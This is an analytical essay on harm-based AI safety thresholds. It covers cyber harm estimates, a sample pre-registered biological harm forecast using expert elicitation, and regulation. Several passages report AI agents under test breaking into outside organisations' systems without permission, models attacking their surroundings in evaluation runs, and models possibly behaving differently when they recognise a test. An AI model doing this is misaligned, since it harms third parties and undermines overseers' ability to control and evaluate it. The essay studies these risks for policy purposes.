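Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to express the companies' different thresholds in a common unit, the extra harm a model should cause in a year. For each kind of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it.

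They start from an estimate by other researchers that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Those researchers combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for global security spending, so the estimate includes the cost of defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about 3% of the $500 billion estimate.

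Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The figures with AI are for a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Ransomware against large companies | Without AI | Extra attempts due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50,000 | 5,000 |
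| Chance of success | 50% | 60% |
| Harm per success | $4 million | $4 million |
| Harm a year | $100 billion | $12 billion |

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The extra 5,000 attempts are an assumption. Anterola and colleagues say they chose all of the model's values themselves, for illustration. They set the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. They say a mature version should use expert estimates gathered with a method like that of Murray and colleagues.

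They also calculated the chance of success another way, by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure they used. Using 8.4% instead would reduce the added harm from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They call the discrepancy an open question.

The estimate could also be too low, because it includes no benefit from AI for existing attackers. If their success rate rose from 50% to 60% as well, the same formula would add $20 billion, for a total of $32 billion. Reasonable assumptions about this one kind of attack therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 20.

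#### Could anyone see the increase?

The central estimate implies 3,000 more successful ransomware attacks a year on top of 25,000, which would raise the monthly count from about 2,080 to 2,330. Chance alone would usually change the monthly count by fewer than 100, so the increase should be obvious within a month or two if investigators recorded every attack and nothing else changed.

The count can also change because police break up criminal groups or companies improve their defences. Many victims don't report incidents, though this matters less if the share who do stays the same. These changes could easily hide a 12% increase, but probably not a doubling. A forecaster would need to record how much the count normally varies before deciding which of these increases a year's data could reveal.

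Losses take longer to check than incidents. Across all ten kinds of attack, Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in losses, or about 14% of the baseline. That increase would not show up in a comparison of old and new global estimates, because the old estimate has a tenfold range. A consistent yearly series would be better, even if it covered only reported losses. The FBI published its 2024 total in 2025, and on that schedule its 2026 total would appear in 2027. The 2024 figure is only useful as a baseline, because it predates the first use of either OpenAI threshold.

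AI may also reduce losses. Help Net Security reports that organisations with early access to Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, though finding a flaw stops attackers from using it only once the owner fixes it. Anterola and colleagues leave defensive benefits out of their main estimate. If AI-assisted defence prevented half of the added harm from simpler attacks, such as phishing, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Flat losses in 2026 could therefore mean that AI had given attackers little help, or that it had helped defenders about as much as attackers.

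### A trigger that the harm figures do not set

The paper proposes a minimum threshold for all companies. A company would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated network attack at least once in a preset number of attempts, with a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to the stronger model. The proposed threshold would have required both companies to add safeguards.

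Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But the lower end of the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore meet the threshold in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. Requiring the lower end to exceed 2% would partly fix this, since a model would then need two successes in ten attempts.

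The harm estimates do not determine the threshold, which is a more serious problem for testing it against events. Anterola and colleagues write that the minimum would stand even if those estimates changed, because it marks a real change in what models can do. This makes the threshold easier to defend, but it also means that data on losses could not show it to be in the wrong place.

By their own figures, the threshold may even be too high. A model that never completes the simulated attack would add about $50 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing and other simple crimes, and a model at GPT-5.5's level would add about $56 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the harm from GPT-5.5 would therefore come from abilities that do not meet the threshold. This result is tentative, because the split between simple and sophisticated attacks is also an assumption. But a company that published such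 figures beside its threshold would have to explain why it set the threshold there.

### Why the paper sets no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biology but assign no values to the number of attacks or the harm from each. They argue that attempts, successes and losses in cybersecurity leave records that can be used to correct bad estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that none of these can be observed.

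They also found no suitable test for a trigger. It would need to be hard enough that the best models do not already get nearly full marks, be validated by several groups, and cover every stage of an attack. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of the work. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering all of it, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as plans made without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic treated a ratio of 2 as a signal for concern. It judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. With so few participants, the differences between models may be noise.

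The paper describes what a biological threshold would require but doesn't give a number. Experts would estimate how much AI helps an attacker at each stage, and a company would have to act if the combined estimated gain were large enough, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. The gain would have to come mainly from the physical stages, where most attackers now fail. Nobody has yet collected such estimates in a form that all the companies accept.

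Righetti had less reason to hold back, because he was trying to show how large the risk might be, not to set a rule for every company. The paper also overstates the difference between the two fields. Its cyber estimate starts from a measured total, but the number of attempts, success rates and losses for each kind of attack are guesses too. In cybersecurity, however, someone could replace those guesses with data within a year or two.

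### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers used AI to automate much of an operation that would otherwise have needed more people, which is close to the harm that OpenAI attached to its High level. But the attacks happened before OpenAI had treated any model as High in cybersecurity.

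The paper's proposed threshold would probably have missed it as well. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that same month, failed to complete the simulated network attack in all 15 attempts, and the spies had used an earlier model. They could direct the model themselves, so they did not need one that could complete an attack alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, had called the wording of OpenAI's High threshold vague and warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work.

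Still, one campaign is weak evidence that the thresholds are too high. State hackers broke into organisations long before they had AI, and nobody outside the group knows how many of these targets it would have reached without Claude.

The best-known incidents of 2026 had no outside attacker. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real companies' systems without permission. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that these attacks happened during internal tests, but it counts three models rather than three incidents. A forecast of "three incidents" would need a rule for counting such cases.

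There is less public evidence of the harm that the thresholds emphasised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November 2026 Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with an attacker's system for finding and exploiting software flaws. NDTV reports that OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by malicious hackers. Both reports suggest that attackers are interested, but neither gives the number of victims or the amount of money lost.

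### Harm by a route the forecast left out

Without a forecast that gives a separate number for each route to harm, defenders and critics of the cyber thresholds can both cite the 2026 break-ins as support. Defenders could say that the year proved the thresholds right, because capable models appeared and break-ins followed. Critics could answer that the thresholds were about criminals and spies, while these break-ins came from the developers' own tests.

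OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. In describing its High level, it also says that a model able to escape the company's technical restrictions could make all other risks harder to track, and it requires safeguards against such behaviour before large-scale internal use. But it describes the harm as a loss of control inside OpenAI and doesn't mention outside victims. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the company was naming both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself as routes to serious cyber harm.

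Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would cause less than $10 million of added harm a year if its developer used it only internally, compared with $67.9 billion if anyone could use it. The internal-use figure includes misuse by insiders, security breaches and theft, but not attacks by the model itself during a test. Their paper is dated 20 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face break-in. The estimate may still be right in dollars, since a break-in need not be expensive. If they had forecast the number of outside organisations breached, the omission would have been obvious immediately.

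Separate forecasts would help. For example, a company could predict how many outside organisations will suffer break-ins in the year after its model reaches the High level, and a reviewer could later count them.

| Who used the model | Expected if misuse has risen as the company claims | Expected if it has not | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The company's own agents, under test | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
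| Total | 6.1 | 1.6 | 6 |

If the company had forecast only the total, the six break-ins would have seemed to favour its claim by about 34 to 1. But the two break-ins by outside attackers, counted separately, favour the critic by about 5.6 to 1. The four caused by the company's own agents are not evidence about attackers, but they show that its estimate of 0.1 for such break-ins was far too low. One badly isolated test system could have allowed all four, so they may not be independent errors.

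The company would then have learned that its model was dangerous, though mainly for a reason it had given little weight. It might be right to keep the threshold, but it would need different safeguards, because filters that refuse hostile customers offer no protection in a test where the company has switched them off. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the incident is rare evidence of unmitigated risk, because the agents were working without those safeguards.

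The incident also had a larger effect on OpenAI's decisions than any count of attacks by criminals. The company paused some training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and Astra's test results as joint reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that training paused again in late September, after more incidents with agents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

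OpenAI has built a test that is a possible leading indicator for the internal route. Modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it gives agents very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The Insider reports that in a later test of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits less than 1% of the time, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. If the test measures the real danger, break-ins by agents under test should become rarer with newer models, provided that developers do not run many more agents or give them more access. But OpenAI worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a low score followed by another real break-in would count against the test as well as the model.

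## How would a harm forecast be written, judged and tied to a decision?

A harm forecast has to be specific enough that people who disagree about the danger can later agree on whether it came true. The registration below is a hypothetical example for a biological threshold similar to OpenAI's High level or Anthropic's CB-1, and its numbers are invented except where a source is cited.

### A sample registration

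| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A model at this level gives untrained people real help in making a known virus that could cause an epidemic |
| Trigger | With its refusals switched off, the model reaches fixed scores on two named tests of practical laboratory biology |
| Certifier | A government AI institute that neither advises the developer nor takes its money |
| Period | 1 March 2027, the assumed date of certification, to 28 February 2029 |
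| Branches | (a) No added safeguards; (b) the developer's own safeguards; (c) those safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders |
| Main harm | An individual or small group deliberately releases a virus, and the epidemic kills at least 10,000 people |
| Indicator 1, by 30 November 2027 | Successes in a trial where 100 novices with the model and 100 with only the internet try to make a harmless virus |
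| Indicator 2, by 28 February 2029 | Serious attempts by untrained people to make an epidemic virus |
| Indicator 3, by 28 February 2029 | DNA orders that still look suspicious after investigators contact the customer |
| Resolution criteria | A serious attempt means a month's work and at least one physical step, such as buying equipment. One plot counts once. Four of five judges must agree. For the main harm, each judge gives a probability that the release was deliberate, and the average counts |
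| Data sources | Trial records, confidential police and intelligence reports, a single reporting office for DNA suppliers, and the developer's misuse logs |
| Judging body | A virologist, a statistician, two former terrorism investigators and a forecaster, none of whom works for the developer or made the forecasts |
| Reviews | December 2027, March 2028 and March 2029, and within 30 days of any result that calls for tightening. Final count in March 2032 |
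| Results that lead to tightening | 11 or more successes with the model, 33 or more suspicious orders, an untrained person who makes a live epidemic virus with the model's help, or the main harm. The developer limits the model to vetted users at once, and a review decides whether that continues |
| Results that may lead to relaxing | By March 2029, 8 or fewer successes, 27 or fewer suspicious orders and no serious attempt involving the model. Safeguards stay until a review decides |
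| Any other result | Safeguards stay |

The next table gives two expectations for each outcome, one if the model adds the claimed danger and one if it makes no difference.

| Over two years | (a) No added safeguards | (b) Developer's safeguards | (c) Developer's safeguards and compulsory screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the main harm | 2% or 0.3% | 1.2% or 0.3% | 0.5% or 0.2% |
| Successes per 100 novices with the model | 16 or 6 | 16 or 6 | 16 or 6 |
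| Serious attempts found | 2.1 or 1.0 | 1.6 or 1.0 | 1.4 or 1.0 |
| Suspicious orders | 48 or 24 | 40 or 24 | 66 or 60 |

The trigger is a pair of test scores because a developer needs an answer before it releases a model, and a trial with novices takes months. The trial serves as the first indicator, checking whether the scores correspond to results in the laboratory. The required scores are fixed so that a developer can't avoid the trigger by comparing its model with others that are almost as capable. The forecast period starts only when the model is found to have met the threshold, not when a developer takes precautions without that finding.

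The definition of the main harm doesn't mention AI, so the judges don't have to establish whether the attacker used it. The forecast puts the probability of this harm at 2% with the AI capability and 0.3% without it, which are Righetti's yearly risks doubled to cover two years. Averaging the judges' probabilities avoids a deadlock like the one over the origin of COVID-19, which left the Rees–Pinker bet unsettled. Two years without an epidemic would barely test these probabilities, but the forecast needs them because this is the harm that would justify the safeguards.

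The three indicators come from different record-keepers, and none depends only on the developer's account. Jackson and colleagues suggest that pre-registered risk thresholds will probably need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory research does, which is a reason to use only three indicators.

In the trial, the expected six successes are close to the 2025 result, and the expected 16 add Righetti's ten percentage points. If the true success rate is 16%, there is a 94% chance of 11 or more successes and a 1.5% chance of eight or fewer. If it is 6%, there is a 4% chance of 11 or more and an 85% chance of eight or fewer. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because they argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also advise researchers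 to test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, rather than treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety.

The sample trial comes close to the 95% standard only because it treats the 6% rate as known. A trial that relied only on comparing its own two groups would need about 250 people in each. The internet-only group is there to check the 6% rate. If more than ten of its members succeed, the tasks have probably become easier, and the judges should discard the cut-offs and arrange another trial.

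The figures for branch (a) assume that attempts occur at Righetti's rates and that investigators find one in five. Serious attempts are a weak indicator on their own. Under branch (b), finding none in two years would favour "no difference" by only 1.8 to 1. Attempts are still worth recording because each case shows how far an untrained person got and which model they used. The final count is in 2032 because lone terrorists prepare for more than five years, on average, before they are arrested.

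Someone would have to count suspicious orders before the trigger to find out whether 24 in two years is normal. Compulsory screening would raise the count even if it discouraged attackers, because more suppliers would report. Under branch (c) the two expectations are so close that the indicator is almost useless. The order cut-offs in the registration apply only to branch (b), and the judges would have to recalculate them if the law changed midway.

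### Who should forecast, and how

The sample forecast would use 16 forecasters: six specialists in virology or biosecurity, six superforecasters, two people who test AI models and two terrorism investigators. In the novice trial, superforecasters' predictions came closest to the success rates, while virologists may have judged the effect of AI better. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that generalists could estimate how much AI helps with a specific technical step. The organisers should therefore publish each group's median as well as the combined one.

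The forecasters would follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, since groups gain little accuracy beyond about 12. A coordinator manages the timetable, a facilitator leads the discussion and an analyst processes the answers. The government institute, which needs the forecast for a decision, would be the "problem owner". At least two outside specialists should check the questions for ambiguity. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, so it should begin well before a model reaches the trigger.

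1. **Investigate.** Forecasters work alone, though they may consult anyone outside the group. For a probability, each gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on one number. For a count, they also state how confident they are that the range contains the truth, from 50% to 100%.
2. **Discuss.** The analyst puts the ranges on a common scale and shows everyone the answers under code names. The facilitator asks what could make the true number very high or very low. The purpose is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement.
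3. **Estimate.** Each forecaster answers again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers by a method chosen beforehand and publishes the individual answers too.

Suppose a forecaster expects 40 suspicious orders and is 50% confident that the true number will be between 30 and 60. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/50, which gives 24 to 72. The forecaster can change this range in the second round if it looks wrong.

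Discussion among experts can correct an average distorted by one outlier. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. The first-round average was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had given 0.5 or less. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14.

Hemming and colleagues usually average the answers, although they cite large comparisons in which their method did worse than combining full probability distributions. Averaging is risky for rare catastrophes. If 15 forecasters say 0.1% and one says 20%, the average is 1.3%, more than ten times what 15 of the 16 believe. The sample would use the median but publish the average beside it, because the median stays the same however high the highest forecast is.

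The protocol has a fairly good record elsewhere. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that it did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. Neither result shows that it works for epidemics. Hemming and colleagues suggest testing experts on questions with checkable answers, and predicting the results of the next novice trial would be a suitable test.

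Medical researchers use the same protocol to plan trials for rare diseases, which have few patients to learn from. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends pre-registering the elicitation. Jiang and colleagues also advise organisers to record why experts decline, because experts eager to take part may hold stronger views. Such a record would also be useful in AI biosecurity.

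The developer should supply the model and answer technical questions, but it should not choose the forecasters or judges. It could file its own forecast beside the group's, to record what it knows about its safeguards, but the group's forecast would remain the official one. Participants in the workshop agreed that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit its model. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as one possible protection against such conflicts of interest.

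### When should a result change the threshold?

Suppose the forecasters initially see a 20% chance that the model adds the claimed danger. The table gives the yearly cost of three choices in billions of dollars. The figure of 100 is Righetti's valuation of the extra deaths, and the other figures are invented.

| Choice | Cost if the model makes no difference | Cost if it adds the danger |
|---|---|---|
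| Relax: remove the added safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| Keep the safeguards | 2 | 42 |
| Tighten: offer the model only to vetted users | 12 | 22 |

The present safeguards cost $2 billion a year and would prevent $60 billion of harm if the danger is real. The tighter ones cost $12 billion and would prevent $90 billion. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected cost is $20 billion for relaxing the safeguards, $10 billion for keeping them and $14 billion for tightening them. Relaxing is cheapest when the chance of danger is below about 3%, and tightening is cheapest when it is above 33%.

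Tightening requires the probability of the danger to rise from 20% to 33%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the danger. Relaxing requires it to fall from 20% to 3%, which takes a ratio of about 7 against. These ratios determine the sample's cut-offs. Eleven successes in the trial favour the danger by 2.2 to 1, which is enough to tighten. Nine favour "no difference" by about 4 to 1, which is not enough to relax, but eight favour it by 12 to 1, which is. For suspicious orders, 33 favour the danger by 2.4 to 1, enough to tighten, and 27 favour "no difference" by 9 to 1, enough to relax.

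The asymmetry depends on the forecasters' starting probability. If they had started at 5%, they would have needed a ratio of only 1.5 to relax the safeguard but 9.5 to tighten it. Safety does not always require stronger evidence for relaxing a safeguard than for tightening it, and a company that assumed it did could keep a useless safeguard for years.

By this arithmetic, eight successes would justify relaxing without waiting for the count of DNA orders. The sample requires both the trial result and the order count because a trial with novices cannot show whether the model helps trained biologists, and the orders may reveal some of those biologists.

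The largest number in the table is also the least certain. If the danger would cost $10 billion a year and the safeguards prevented the same share of it, relaxing them would be cheapest even at the initial 20%. The top of Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with the AI capability is nearly 90 times the bottom, so a tenfold error is quite possible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety for this reason. Reviewers should see the best choice for a low, a central and a high estimate of harm, and explain which estimate they used.

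None of these results should permanently move the threshold by itself. A supplier's software update might double the number of suspicious orders, or harm might come by a route nobody forecast, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A review can investigate, but a developer could also use it to postpone an unwelcome decision. Under the sample, safeguards therefore tighten immediately, and the review has 30 days to confirm or reverse the change. Any relaxation of safeguards has to wait for the review's decision, because a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, whereas a mistaken restriction costs a month's money.

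Forecasts also need updates between fixed review dates. Most workshop participants thought an update should follow new evidence, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. If a stronger model appears during the two years, the old trial no longer describes the best available help. The judges should finish scoring the old forecast, and the forecasters should write a new one.

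### Practical objections

A detailed list of expected attacks could help an attacker. The developer could publish the trigger, the expected numbers and the actions, while an official registry keeps the names of viruses, the trial tasks and the signs that make an order suspicious confidential. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes host a secure registry for studies of this kind, with limited access and independent review. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file so that others could later detect any change to it. The registry would have to disclose how many forecasts each developer had filed, because a developer could otherwise file ten and reveal only the one that came true.

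Developers may prefer forecasts that suit them. A low number makes a model look safe, while a high one lets the company credit its safeguards if little harm occurs. Using independent forecasters removes part of this incentive. The "no difference" column removes more, because the company gets credit for an absence of harm only if its own forecast differs from what critics expected. Legal risk may also discourage honest forecasts. If a company writes down a 1.2% chance of an epidemic and releases the model anyway, lawyers will quote that number after any disaster. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosure. This protection would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a danger just by predicting it.

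A forecast can also prevent the harm it predicts. If DNA suppliers read it and start checking customers more carefully, fewer attacks may follow. The branches account for this only if someone records when each new protection began. The trial is less exposed to this problem because publicity about biological attacks should not affect how well novices grow cells.

Exact numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Raman and colleagues note that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear threshold. Aviation can be stricter. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and regulators have a great many flights to check. There is no such record for epidemics, so the 2% in the sample is used only to compare the costs of different choices.

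Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) go further in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, arguing that AI is hard to predict and that governments should prepare responses that work in many possible futures. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a virus spread by people without symptoms. This is a good argument against preparing only for the harms in a forecast. Governments still have to decide whether a particular threshold is worth its cost, and Mengesha and colleagues themselves recommend revisiting plans when conditions pass signposts agreed beforehand.

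### What existing rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Its chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents* describes it as a voluntary way for companies to meet duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires developers of the most advanced models to estimate the risks and compare them with tiers they defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

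The Code also covers dates. METR (2025) published a sample company framework, based mainly on the Code, with a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers. These estimates forecast when a model will have an ability, not how much harm will follow.

As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It defines these risks by harm rather than ability, as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical safety incidents. Those reports could supply the data for judging a forecast if their definitions match the forecast's.

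Anthropic's Risk Reports need not include a dated probability of harm. None of these descriptions of the rules includes a requirement to predict a number of incidents and later compare that number with what happened. The Code and SB 53 do call for more than a capability test, and Jackson and colleagues find that both largely leave the method undefined. A company could therefore probably include a harm forecast in its assessment without waiting for a new law.

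The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) might eventually encourage companies to file harm forecasts. Its signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, but AI risk modelling has no agreed state of the art yet. If several companies filed forecasts and outsiders found them useful, regulators could begin to expect them from other companies.

### What states sharing a halt trigger would have to agree on

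Under a shared trigger, several states would commit to halting training when any developer's model met it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action. They also find that there is currently no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a company's published threshold. The states would first need to agree on the exact tests and on inspectors who could run them on unreleased models, including a rival country's.

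They would also have to agree on how evidence changes the decision. Suppose both states accept the cost table above, but one initially puts the probability of the danger at 20% and the other at 60%. A trial with eight successes would lower these to about 2% and 11%. The first state would want to relax the restrictions and the second would not, although neither disputes the result. If they wrote the cut-offs into the agreement as numbers of successes and incidents, they would not have to agree on the probability, but they would still have to bargain over those numbers before the trial.

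Intelligence is harder to use as evidence because a government that discovers a plot may not want to reveal how it did so, and one that wants the halt to end has a reason to report nothing. The agreement should therefore give most weight to laboratory trials that each state can observe and repeat. Counts of attempts could still prompt an emergency review, but a lack of reports should not end a halt unless the other states can check it.

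Finally, the states would need a judging body and a rule for what happens when it cannot agree. Workshop participants considered a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of the danger. Requiring unanimity to start or end a halt would let any one member block that decision. A workable compromise might let a majority start a temporary halt and require a larger majority to extend it after the first review.
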